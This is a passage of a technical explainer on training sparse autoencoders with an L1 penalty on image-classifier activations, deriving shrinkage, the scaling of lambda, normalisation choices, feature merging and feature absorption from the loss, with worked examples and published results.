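# Sparse autoencoders with an L1 penalty on image-model activations

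## How a sparse autoencoder is applied to an image classifier

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to describe the internal activity of a larger one. It takes the list of numbers that one layer of the larger network produces for an input and rebuilds it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing a person could name, such as fur or a curve bending to the left. In the simplest version, an L1 penalty keeps the number of directions in the sum small by adding a penalty on the total size of the coefficients to the training error. The technique became popular on language models in 2023, and within two years researchers had applied it to image classifiers and other image models. They have not settled whether a penalty that suits one of these networks suits another, or whether sums of directions describe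 the networks' activity well.

### Neurons, superposition and directions

An image classifier turns the pixel values of a picture into one score for each label on a fixed list. ImageNet, the usual training set, has about 1.2 million pictures and 1,000 labels. The classifier computes the scores in a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The outputs of a layer partway through are called intermediate activations. In a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole picture, these activations form a grid. Each grid position has a list of, say, 512 numbers that depend on the surrounding part of the picture. This list is called an activation vector. A neuron is the same entry of that vector across all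 positions and pictures.

An image classifier can sometimes be interpreted one neuron at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points to the early layers of InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier from 2014, where many neurons match specific visual features such as curves. Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites the classic example of an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows a similar neuron that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. When a neuron like this has a high value, an analyst can't tell from that value alone which of these things was in the picture.

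The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues deliberately produced it in a toy network that had to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in the shape of a pentagon. The drawback is interference, because a feature that overlaps with another appears slightly present whenever the other one is. Rare features are seldom present together, though, and the ReLU can filter out much of the remaining noise. High-dimensional spaces also make overlap easier to keep small, because a space with n dimensions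 has only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. This evidence comes from small networks on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real ones.

A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with one neuron that is either on or off, and four mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which calls for a different prediction. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A correctly and must otherwise guess among three options, for an average cross-entropy loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two options, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. The same applies to image classifiers, which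 usually train on the same kind of loss. This limits any later analysis, because if a layer responds identically to A and B, no dictionary can recover the difference from its activations.

If superposition is tractable, it is because of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that concepts are directions in activation space and that activations are sums of them. Elhage and colleagues split the hypothesis into decomposability (an activation vector can be described through features that make sense independently of each other) and linearity (each feature has its own direction, and its strength is how far the vector extends along it). Only the step from feature strengths to the activation vector has to be linear. The feature itself can be a highly nonlinear function of the pixels, as "contains a dog's snout" is. The main argument for the hypothesis is that most of a network's arithmetic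 consists of weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can detect a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction, but generally cannot if it is stored some other way.

Bricken and colleagues found thousands of interpretable directions but still thought that some features might be continuous families with more than one dimension. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes recent work in which interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction, but adds that sparse methods can still find local structure in that geometry.

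Superposition and linearity together turn interpretation into a mathematical problem. Each activation vector of length 512 is a weighted sum of a few directions out of perhaps several thousand, and the analyst knows neither the directions nor the weights. Even if the directions were known, finding the weights would mean solving 512 equations in thousands of unknowns, which have infinitely many solutions. But nearly all the weights are zero, and compressed sensing gives the conditions under which knowing this is enough to recover them.

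### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

The search for such a dictionary began with images. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) looked for a code for natural images in which few elements are active at a time. The result accounted for the response properties of simple cells in the mammalian primary visual cortex, which are localised, oriented and selective for structure at a particular scale. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) examined codes with more elements than the input has effective dimensions, as superposition requires.

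In its standard modern form, sparse coding finds the coefficients h for an input x by minimising ‖x − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁, where the columns of W are the dictionary. This requires a separate optimisation for every input. An SAE replaces the optimisation with a learned encoder that computes the coefficients directly from x. Bricken and colleagues first tried several classic dictionary methods. They preferred the SAE, though it is a weaker method, because it scales to billions of inputs and because a stronger solver might extract features from the activations that the network itself cannot, since each neuron computes only a single weighted sum.

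Two papers established the use of SAEs on language models in the autumn of 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studied two small Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues decomposed the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into between 512 and 131,072 directions. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) then applied the L1 version to InceptionV1, the convolutional network that had made polysemantic neurons famous. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) applied it to vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and exchange information between the patches at every layer.

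### The equations

Let x be an activation vector of length d. The SAE has one hidden layer with m units, usually many more than d, and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts both matrices and both bias vectors to minimise, on average over a large collection of vectors,

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Each of the m hidden units is a latent, and its value zᵢ gives the strength of one direction. That direction is the i-th column of W_dec, called the atom dᵢ, and the atoms together form the dictionary. The encoder subtracts the vector b_dec from its input, and the decoder adds it back. Because the ReLU rules out negative values, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents. The coefficient λ controls the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity. It is hard to choose because the penalty also lowers the values of latents that should be active, an effect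 called shrinkage.

Apart from the constant b_dec, the decoder is linear, so x̂ is a weighted sum of atoms and doubling a latent doubles its contribution. The encoder is linear until the ReLU. Latent i takes a weighted sum of the entries of x, adds a bias, and is active exactly when the result is positive, which means that x lies on one side of a flat boundary. Within a region where the same latents stay active, x̂ is therefore a linear function of x plus a constant, and its slope changes where a latent switches on or off. In classic sparse coding the coefficients are chosen jointly, so an atom that fits the input well drives the coefficient of a similar atom to zero. A one-step encoder computes each latent separately and can only approximate this effect through its weights. Bricken and colleagues found that when two atoms were close together, the matching encoder directions tilted further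 apart, which reduced confusion between them. They therefore kept the encoder and decoder separate, whereas Cunningham and colleagues made one the transpose of the other, which halves the memory the SAE needs.

An L1 penalty on the latents alone does not enforce sparsity if the atoms can have any length. Multiplying every atom by 10 and dividing every latent by 10 leaves W_dec z, and therefore the reconstruction, unchanged, but reduces ‖z‖₁ to a tenth. Training could repeat this rescaling and push the penalty toward zero without turning off any latent. One remedy is to fix every atom at length 1. Stevens and colleagues rescale the columns of W_dec to this length after every update, and beforehand remove the part of the gradient that would only change their length. Gorton leaves the lengths free and scales each latent in the penalty by the length of its atom. The penalty becomes λ Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖,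 which does not fall when an atom grows and its latent shrinks to match.

Two published values of λ can be compared only after checking whether each loss term is summed or averaged. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the entries of the vector but sum the L1 term over the latents. Someone who sums both needs a λ larger by a factor of d, or 512 in the example below, to train the same SAE.

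### From a frozen classifier to a trained dictionary

The researcher freezes the classifier's weights, chooses a layer, runs images through the network, and records the activation vectors at that layer. The SAE receives only these vectors, without the pixels or labels.

A convolutional layer with a 14 by 14 grid and 512 channels produces 196 vectors of length 512 for each image. The expansion factor is the number of latents divided by the length of the activation vector, so a factor of 8 gives 4,096 latents. The encoder and decoder then have 512 × 4,096 weights each, about 4.2 million in total, plus 4,608 biases. The activations take up far more space than these parameters, since one pass over ImageNet produces about 235 million vectors, or about 480 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

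Most researchers therefore train on a sample of the activation vectors. Gorton took ten grid positions from each ImageNet picture and favoured those with large activations, because most positions in InceptionV1, such as background, produce small ones. This saves computing time, but the SAE then trains on a higher proportion of large activations than real pictures produce. Stevens and colleagues drew 100 million patch vectors at random, subtracted the mean vector and scaled each one to length 1, which puts layers and networks with very different activation sizes on one scale before λ is applied.

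The vectors are then shuffled so that each training batch mixes many pictures instead of grouping the 196 neighbouring views of one picture. Training uses ordinary gradient descent with large batches (8,192 vectors for Bricken and colleagues, 16,384 for Stevens and colleagues). The amount of data varies widely. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion text activations and considered it important never to repeat one, and they list repeated passes over the data among the factors that affect how many latents stop working. Gorton reached 5 billion by going over the ImageNet sample about 500 times. Image collections are small compared with text corpora, so anyone who trains on them has to repeat data or use less of it.

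Some latents stop activating during training and never start again, because a latent that is always zero receives no gradient. Bricken and colleagues reset these latents at four points in the run. For each one, they picked an input that the SAE reconstructed badly and set the latent's atom to point at that input. They also gave the latent small encoder weights, so that it would activate only weakly at first and not disrupt the others.

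The part of the image that an activation vector describes depends on the network, and this affects how to read every number that follows. A vector from a convolutional grid describes a bounded region around its position. In a vision transformer each patch also has a vector, but the patches have exchanged information, so a latent that is active on a patch of sky may be responding to the aeroplane next to it. Many transformers also have a class token, a vector that belongs to no patch and summarises the whole image. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on such whole-image vectors from three networks: DINOv2 (trained on images alone), CLIP (trained to match images with captions) and the convolutional classifier ResNet. Each image then gives one vector instead of the grid's 196, so the SAE has far less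 to train on and its latents cannot show where in the image a concept appears.

In a convolutional layer, the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer's residual stream, the main stream of vectors running through it, has no such preferred axes. Finding that SAE latents are cleaner than the raw coordinates is therefore a more modest result there than in InceptionV1.

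### Measures

R² is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction reproduces. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the total squared error to the total squared distance of the vectors from their mean. A perfect SAE scores 1, and one that always returns the mean scores 0. Because R² weights all variance equally, an R² of 0.9 is not enough to tell whether the missing tenth was noise or something the classifier depends on.

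L0 is the number of latents active on an input, normally averaged over many inputs. Density is L0 as a share of all latents, so 20 active out of 4,096 is a density of about 0.5%. Bricken and colleagues instead define density as the fraction of inputs on which a given latent is active, but averaging that fraction over all latents gives the same number. The number of activations per image also depends on which vectors are encoded. An L0 of 20 on the class token means 20 latents describe the whole image, while an L0 of 20 on each of 196 patches adds up to 3,920 activations, in which the same latents may repeat often or rarely.

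A latent is dead if it never, or almost never, becomes active, and the exact cutoff is a convention. Bricken and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it stayed inactive for 12,500 training steps, or roughly 100 million vectors. They also found a cluster of latents that a strict count of dead latents would leave out. These were active on about one in ten million inputs, and almost none were interpretable.

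Coherence is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms. It is 0 if all atoms are perpendicular and 1 if two of them coincide. With more atoms than dimensions it cannot be 0, and for 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions the lowest possible value is around 0.04. Coherence matters because overlap between atoms makes a sparse decomposition ambiguous. However, it reflects only the most similar pair, so a single duplicate raises it to 1 even if the other atoms are well spread.

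Another measure is needed to tell whether a latent means anything. The monosemanticity score, from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), is based on how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another. A separate, already trained image network turns every test image into a vector, and the cosine between two vectors is used as the similarity of their images. The latent's activations are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each pair of images is weighted by the product of its two activations, and the score is the weighted average similarity. In a user study of 1,000 questions, people shown two sets of images picked the set with the higher score as the more focused one 79% of the time. Agreement was 55.7%, slightly above chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

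The weakness of the monosemanticity score is that it depends on a separate image network. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports an average cosine similarity between images of 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.07 for DINOv3, and the monosemanticity scores followed the same order. Scores computed with CLIP are therefore inflated, and scores can be compared only if they were computed with the same network. The paper proposes a substitute that needs no separate network. It measures how much the sets of active latents overlap between images that activate the latent being scored.

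The autointerpretability score measures how well a description of a latent predicts its values. In the procedure Cunningham and colleagues describe, a language model is given samples on which the latent is active and writes a short description. It then uses the description to predict the latent's value on new samples, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. The procedure was developed for text, so applying it to images requires a model that accepts images. The score can also be misleading. When Bricken and colleagues ran the procedure on SAE features from a language model with random weights, the median score was higher than for the trained model, because many of the random model's features fired on a single token and were trivial to describe.

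### Inspecting a latent

To work out what a latent detects, someone has to inspect the inputs that activate it, usually starting with the images or patches on which it is most active. These can mislead, because the top twenty examples can share a theme that is absent at lower activations. Gorton instead divides the range from zero to the latent's highest observed value into ten equal intervals and samples from each. If the examples show curves in the top interval but unrelated content in the fourth, the latent either is not a clean curve detector or is one only above some threshold.

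Feature visualisation starts with an arbitrary image and adjusts its pixels step by step to raise the latent's activation. Real photographs of boats nearly always contain water, so a viewer cannot tell from them alone whether a latent responds to boats or to water. A synthetic image can help to separate the two. Stevens and colleagues object that such images are sometimes unrealistic or misleading, and that they show what activates a latent but not whether the network uses it.

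That second objection applies to photographs as well. An SAE learns from activations only, so it could pick up regularities in the data that play no part in the classifier's decision. The test is to change a latent and see what happens to the output. Stevens and colleagues encode x, reconstruct it, and keep the reconstruction error e = x − x̂. They then change latent i from zᵢ to a new value zᵢ′, decode again, add e back, and pass the result to the rest of the network. Written out, everything except the change cancels:

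x′ = x + (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)dᵢ

The network receives its original activation vector, shifted along the atom of the edited latent. If the latent's value stays the same, so does the vector, even when the autoencoder reconstructs it poorly. In one example, lowering a latent that responds to blue feathers changed the prediction for a photograph from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue.

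Some experiments do not add the SAE's reconstruction error back. For its steering experiments, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* sets the chosen latent to a fixed value on every patch and replaces the original vectors with the decoder's output. The later layers therefore receive vectors altered by both the intended change and the reconstruction error, and either can change the model's output.

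## What the L1 penalty does, derived from its loss

The L1 penalty sets a latent to zero when its direction is only weakly present in the activation vector, and lowers the latent's value when the direction is strongly present. A dictionary with a single atom is enough to derive both effects.

### One atom

Suppose an activation vector consists of one unit-length atom d at strength a, so that x = ad. The SAE reconstructs it as zd, where z is the value of the latent and cannot be negative. The squared error is (a − z)², and the loss is

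(a − z)² + λz

The slope of this loss with respect to z is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero at z = a − λ/2. If a is smaller than λ/2, that value would be negative, and the lowest loss the SAE can reach is at z = 0. The optimum is therefore

z = max(0, a − λ/2)

This function, called the soft threshold, sets a direction's strength to zero if it is below λ/2 and otherwise subtracts λ/2 from it. With λ = 1, a strength of 4 becomes 3.5 and a strength of 0.4 becomes 0.

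The L1 penalty produces exact zeros because its slope stays at λ all the way down to zero. Raising z slightly above 0 lowers the squared error at a rate of 2a and raises the penalty at a rate of λ, so for a weak direction, where 2a < λ, it increases the total loss. A squared penalty, λz², is flat at zero. Its optimum is z = a/(1 + λ), which at λ = 1 halves every strength but leaves every latent on.

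If the dictionary has several atoms and they are perpendicular, the same formula applies to each one separately. This is because the squared error splits into one term (aᵢ − zᵢ)² per atom, where aᵢ is the extent of x along atom dᵢ, plus a constant for the part of x outside the atoms' span. A one-layer encoder can compute this optimum exactly by using dᵢ as the weights of latent i, adding a bias of −λ/2 and applying the ReLU. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013), which trained autoencoders on patches of natural images a decade before the work on language models, noted that a ReLU with a bias acts as a shrinking function restricted to positive values.

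Researchers want to keep L0, the number of active latents, small. If the loss added a fixed λ for each active latent, whatever its value, the best choice would be to keep a unchanged when a² is greater than λ and to set it to zero otherwise. At λ = 1, a strength of 4 would stay at 4. But L0 is constant except where it jumps, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow, while the L1 penalty has a slope at every positive value. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, call L1 an imperfect approximation of L0 and name the bias toward zero as one of its drawbacks.

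### Shrinkage

Every active latent loses λ/2, an effect called shrinkage. It also occurs in the Lasso, a form of linear regression with the same penalty, and *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces its first description to a 1996 paper by Tibshirani. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that shrinkage can weaken activations without making them any sparser. In the example above, the latent is active whether its value is 3.5 or 4.

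Subtracting a constant preserves the order of a latent's activations but changes their ratios. At λ = 1, activations of 4 and 1 become 3.5 and 0.5, so the weaker falls from 0.25 to 0.14 of the stronger. This changes any measure that weights images by activation, including the monosemanticity score. A larger λ concentrates the score on the strongest images, which are often the most alike, so the score could rise even if the latent's direction has not changed.

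Wright and Sharkey (2024, *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*) looked for shrinkage in SAEs trained on the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small language model. In five of the layers, the reconstructions were on average only 84% to 89% as long as the original vectors, and in the last layer they were almost full length. Short reconstructions are by themselves weak evidence that the penalty causes shrinkage, because some shortening would appear without it. The best approximation of a vector from a limited set of atoms is a projection, which is never longer than the vector.

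A cleaner test keeps the chosen latents fixed and refits only their values. Gao and colleagues ran the encoder, recorded which latents were active, froze the decoder, and then found the non-negative values of those latents that minimized squared error. In L1-trained SAEs, the refitted values were higher on average. In TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest latents and have no penalty, the values showed no overall shift up or down. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the procedure and found that the values in the L1 SAE rose by nearly a quarter, closing 91% of its reconstruction gap. Refitting can only reduce the error, and it improved the TopK SAE too, so some of that 91% may not be shrinkage. The rise in average values is more specific evidence of shrinkage than the improvement in error.

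If the soft threshold described trained SAEs exactly, adding λ/2 to every active latent would correct its value, although concepts below the threshold would still be missing. Wright and Sharkey used a more flexible correction. They froze the encoder and the atoms, removed the penalty and trained one multiplier per latent, so the same latents stayed active on the same inputs. This lowered the squared error by 6% and recovered about 16% of the predictive performance that the language model lost when they replaced its activations with reconstructions. When they let the atoms change as well, the figures rose to 9% and 24%. Most of the error remained, so a uniform loss of strength per latent accounted for only a small part of it in these SAEs. When they also trained parts of the encoder without the penalty, the codes became much less sparse.

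### Why λ has units

The threshold λ/2 is a strength, so it has the same units as the activations. A suitable value of λ therefore depends on how large the activations are.

Suppose someone multiplies every activation vector by c. For the code to stay the same apart from scale, each latent should also grow by c. The squared error then grows by c², but the L1 norm grows only by c. The new loss is

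c²‖x − x̂‖² + λ′c‖z‖₁ = c²(‖x − x̂‖² + (λ′/c)‖z‖₁)

The factor c² does not affect where the minimum lies, so the new loss has the same minimum as the old one if λ′ = cλ. A layer with activations ten times as large needs a λ ten times as large. If the researcher leaves λ at 1, the threshold stays at 0.5, which corresponds to 0.05 on the old scale, and many more weak directions pass it.

An L0 penalty's coefficient scales differently from an L1 penalty's. When activations grow by a factor of c, the number of active latents does not change, so the L0 coefficient has to grow by a factor of c².

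Whether the loss terms are summed or averaged matters just as much. Averaging the squared error over the d entries requires dividing λ by d to get the same SAE as summing. Some implementations average the penalty over the m latents, which requires multiplying λ by m. The table gives the equivalent λ under each convention for a layer with 512 entries and a dictionary with 4,096 latents.

| Squared error | L1 term | Threshold | Value equivalent to λ = 1 in the first row |
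|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | Summed | λ/2 | 1 |
| Summed, then halved | Summed | λ | 0.5 |
| Averaged over entries | Summed | dλ/2 | 0.00195 |
| Averaged over entries | Averaged over latents | dλ/(2m) | 8 |

Wright and Sharkey's coefficient of 0.002 is equivalent to a λ of about 1 in the summed form, because they averaged the error over 512 entries. Their formula predicts that each active latent loses 0.002 × 512 / 2, or about 0.51, and that any activation weaker than this becomes zero. With the loss in the last row of the table, doubling the number of latents without changing the coefficient halves the penalty on each latent, so a comparison of dictionary sizes also becomes a comparison of penalties.

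### Normalising the activations

The usual remedy is to scale the activations to a standard size before training. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) multiplies the whole dataset by a single constant, chosen so that the average length of a vector is √n, where n is its number of entries. The stated goal is for the same λ to mean the same thing across transformers of different sizes, and the suggested default is λ = 5 with a summed squared error. This scaling removes the dependence on c derived above, because two layers whose activations differ only by a constant factor become identical datasets and need the same λ.

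Anthropic's target of √n gives individual entries a typical size of about 1, however many there are, but it makes the threshold a smaller fraction of the average vector length in wider layers. At λ = 5 the threshold is 2.5, which is 11% of that length in a layer with 512 entries and 5.5% in a layer with 2,048. A concept that takes up 8% of the vector's length therefore falls below the threshold in the narrow layer and above it in the wide one. If the target length were 1 for every layer, a fixed λ would put the threshold at the same percentage in both. Neither rule is obviously right, because the better choice depends on how the length is divided among concepts as networks grow.

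Gao and colleagues instead subtract a mean and scale each vector separately to length 1, and the SAEs that Stevens and colleagues trained on vision transformers used a similar step. Dividing a vector of length r by r before encoding gives the same code, up to scale, as leaving it alone and using a penalty of λr, so the threshold rises with the vector's length. The difference could be large on image grids such as InceptionV1's, where many background positions have short vectors. If one constant scales every vector, a background vector may fall entirely below the threshold and get an empty code. After separate scaling, it is as long as a vector from the middle of an object, and the SAE has to use latents to reconstruct it.

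In *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, Hu reports an effect of input vectors having unequal lengths across layers. SAEs trained on several layers of a language model at once had an L0 of about 100 in some layers and 10 in others. Hu expects shrinkage to be more evident where the inputs are long. The derivation suggests the reverse for relative shrinkage at a fixed λ, because a latent at strength 40 loses the same 0.5 as a latent at strength 4. Total shrinkage can still be greater for longer inputs, since they push more latents above the threshold and each of those latents loses λ/2.

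### Two datasets with the same norm

Normalisation equalises the lengths of vectors, but the threshold acts on individual concepts. Consider two artificial datasets whose vectors all have a squared length of 16. In the first, every vector contains a single concept of strength 4. In the second, every vector contains sixteen perpendicular concepts of strength 1. Assume the SAE for each dataset already has the correct atoms.

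| | One concept of strength 4 | Sixteen concepts of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length | 16 | 16 |
| Latent values at λ = 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 each |
| Squared error at λ = 1 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Latent values at λ = 2 | 3 | all 0 |
| Squared error at λ = 2 | 1 | 16 |

At λ = 1, the SAE loses less than 2% of the squared length in the first dataset and 25% in the second. At λ = 2, the code for the first dataset still works well, but the code for the second is empty. Rescaling the data can't remove this difference, because the two datasets already have the same length by every definition used above.

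If k perpendicular concepts of equal strength make up a vector of squared length S, each has strength √(S/k), and the penalty removes all of them once λ reaches 2√(S/k). Below that point, the squared error is kλ²/4. To match the first dataset's error of 0.25, the second needs λ = 0.25. The right λ is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the number of concepts per vector, which nobody knows before training the SAE.

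Image data could easily differ in this way. A vector for a whole street photograph has more to describe than a vector for one patch of a wall, and a dataset of cluttered scenes has more concepts per picture than a dataset of single objects on plain backgrounds. The same problem can occur within one dataset. If half the pictures resemble the first column and half the second, an autoencoder with λ = 2 describes the simple half fairly well and has no active latents for the other. An average L0 or R² would not show that the failures are all in one half.

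Anthropic's results on language models show that equal lengths do not lead to equal sparsity. With its normalisation, λ = 5 and 131,072 latents, the average L0 was 39 for the neurons of a one-layer model, 70 for the neurons of a middle layer in a four-layer model and 33 for that four-layer model's residual stream. The section on experiments across datasets, layers and networks covers the measured effects of λ in image models.

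### Merging features that occur together

The comparison between the two datasets assumed that the SAE keeps sixteen separate atoms in the second one. If the sixteen concepts always occur together, the SAE can reach a lower loss with a single atom. The sum of the concepts always points in the same direction and has length 4, so one atom along that direction makes the second dataset equivalent to the first. The error at λ = 1 then falls from 4 to 0.25.

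Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions f₁ and f₂ of length 1, and both occur at strength 1. Two latents with atoms f₁ and f₂ reconstruct the sum exactly at a penalty of 2λ. The sum has length √2, so a single latent whose unit-length atom points halfway between f₁ and f₂ also reconstructs it exactly, at a penalty of about 1.41λ. The single latent still has the lower total loss after allowing for shrinkage. At λ = 1, the loss is 1.16 with one latent and 1.5 with two.

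The same geometry explains why an L1 penalty can find correct atoms. Suppose f₁ usually occurs alone, and the dictionary contains the two diagonal directions (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and (f₁ − f₂)/√2 instead of f₁ and f₂. The SAE then needs both latents at about 0.71 to represent f₁, for a total of 1.41, while an atom matching f₁ would need only 1. The penalty therefore favours atoms that point along common activation vectors. These vectors are individual concepts when concepts mostly occur alone, but combinations when concepts mostly occur together.

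If two concepts always occur together, merging them loses no information, because no method could separate them from activations alone. Merging becomes a problem when the concepts also occur apart. A sufficiently large dictionary can keep an atom for each concept and add a third for the combination. The third atom lowers the penalty by 0.59λ whenever both concepts are present and leaves it unchanged otherwise, so adding it reduces the average penalty even if the concepts are statistically independent.

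*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one per colour and one per shape. A larger SAE might learn nine, one for each combination such as "blue square", because only one latent is then active per input instead of two. Each latent in the larger SAE would look interpretable to a person inspecting its images, but none would represent blue on its own. The post *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* makes the same argument about common combinations and L1 regularisation. Some of the latents added by increasing the expansion factor may therefore result from the penalty rather than reveal finer detail.

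### Feature absorption

Concepts in images are often nested, and ImageNet, with its many dog breeds, has a lot of this structure. On a photograph of a dalmatian, an ideal SAE would activate both a "dog" latent and a "dalmatian" latent. The L1 penalty instead favours a solution in which the dalmatian atom includes the dog direction and the dog latent stays off. The dog latent then responds to dogs other than dalmatians, and someone who looks only at the images that activate it most strongly would have no reason to suspect the exception.

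Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption after finding it in SAEs trained on language models. In an SAE for the model Gemma-2-2B, one latent seemed to detect words that start with S fairly well, but it did not activate on "short". A second latent, specific to "short", activated instead. The second latent's atom overlapped with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the first latent's atom did, but the second latent was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of that direction. When the researchers removed the S component from the second latent's atom, switching that latent off no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, so the first-letter information had come from that component.

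Their proof that absorption lowers the loss is short. Let f₁ be the general feature and f₂ the specific one, perpendicular and both of strength 1, and let f₂ occur only together with f₁. Both are present with probability p, and f₁ is present alone with probability q. A number δ between 0 and 1 describes the degree of absorption:

- The general latent has the atom f₁ and the encoder weights f₁ − δf₂.
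- The specific latent has the atom f₂ + δf₁ and the encoder weights f₂.

If only f₁ is present, the general latent has value 1 and the specific latent 0. If both are present, the general latent has value 1 − δ and the specific latent 1, and the reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁ = f₁ + f₂. The reconstruction is exact for every δ. The average L1 norm is

p(2 − δ) + q

which falls as δ rises, so full absorption is cheapest.

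One detail of the proof needs a correction before it applies to most SAEs. The atom f₂ + δf₁ has length √(1 + δ²), up to 1.41, and an SAE that fixes atom lengths at 1 can't use it. The specific latent must then be larger by that factor, and the average norm becomes

p(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + q

The norm keeps falling until δ = 1, so the conclusion still holds, but full absorption lowers the norm by 0.59p instead of p. For example, with p = 0.05 and q = 0.20, the norm drops from 0.30 to 0.27, whereas the original formula gives 0.25.

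Trained SAEs do learn this solution in small tests. Chanin and colleagues generated vectors of length 50 from four perpendicular features and trained an L1 SAE with four latents on them. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only when another did, the specific latent absorbed the general direction, and the SAE still recovered the two unrelated features. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a post that uses the same set-up, reports that on inputs with both features the general latent was at 0 and the specific latent at 1.42, almost exactly the √2 that the merging argument predicts.

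Absorption weakens but doesn't disappear when the general feature's strength varies slightly. In the post's experiment, that strength had a standard deviation of 0.1, and the specific latent could no longer reproduce both features' strengths by itself. The general latent corrected for this by activating weakly, with a value of 0.20 when the general feature was at full strength and 0 when its strength fell to 0.75. In this partial absorption, anyone inspecting the general latent sees a faint activation even though the feature is strong.

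The post also tested a specific feature that occurred on its own 5% of the time. With a coefficient of 0.005, the general latent dropped to 0.61 when the specific feature was present, and with 0.02 it switched off. The derivation explains why a higher λ leads to more absorption. Absorption reduces the penalty by an amount proportional to λ, but it leaves an error whenever the specific feature occurs alone, because the merged atom points only halfway toward that feature. A higher λ makes the reduction large enough to outweigh this error.

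Absorption requires the encoder and decoder to differ, since the general latent's encoder weights contain −f₂ while its atom does not. In the post's toy data, absorption disappeared when the encoder was the transpose of the decoder, as in Cunningham and colleagues' 2023 work. With ten features overlapping in nine dimensions, the tied SAE still recovered every direction, but its reconstruction was no longer exact. The post reports no test of this fix on a real network's activations. Tying the weights also rules out the tilted encoder directions that helped Bricken and colleagues' SAEs distinguish similar atoms.

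In real language models, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Some of these SAEs used sparsity rules other than L1, such as TopK, so the cause is the pressure toward few active latents, and replacing L1 removes shrinkage but not absorption. They counted a case only if the main latent was completely inactive and one other latent clearly took its place, so they missed partial absorption. The task was spelling, and image concepts might be nested more or less tightly than letters and words.

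A strong enough penalty can also push in the opposite direction, so that the general latent replaces the specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, also call this absorption, which invites confusion. They consider k related features active at once, each with an individual part of scale α in addition to what it shares with the others, and an L0 penalty. Coding only the shared direction becomes cheaper than coding the k features separately when λ exceeds

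α²k/(k − 1)

The formula balances a saving of k − 1 active latents against a squared error of α² for each of the k individual parts. With α = 0.5, the boundary is at 0.5 for two features and 0.28 for ten. It does not carry over to an L1 coefficient because the penalty is on L0.

Lowering λ makes the loss favor merging and absorption less, but it doesn't always prevent latents from mixing features. *Sparse but Wrong* finds that an SAE mixes correlated features when its L0 is too low, and also mixes features in other ways when its L0 is too high. It concludes that most commonly used SAEs for language models have an L0 that is too low. If that also holds for image models, a researcher who picks the λ that gives the neatest-looking latents may be picking a value at which those latents already mix features.

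### From the formulas to a trained SAE

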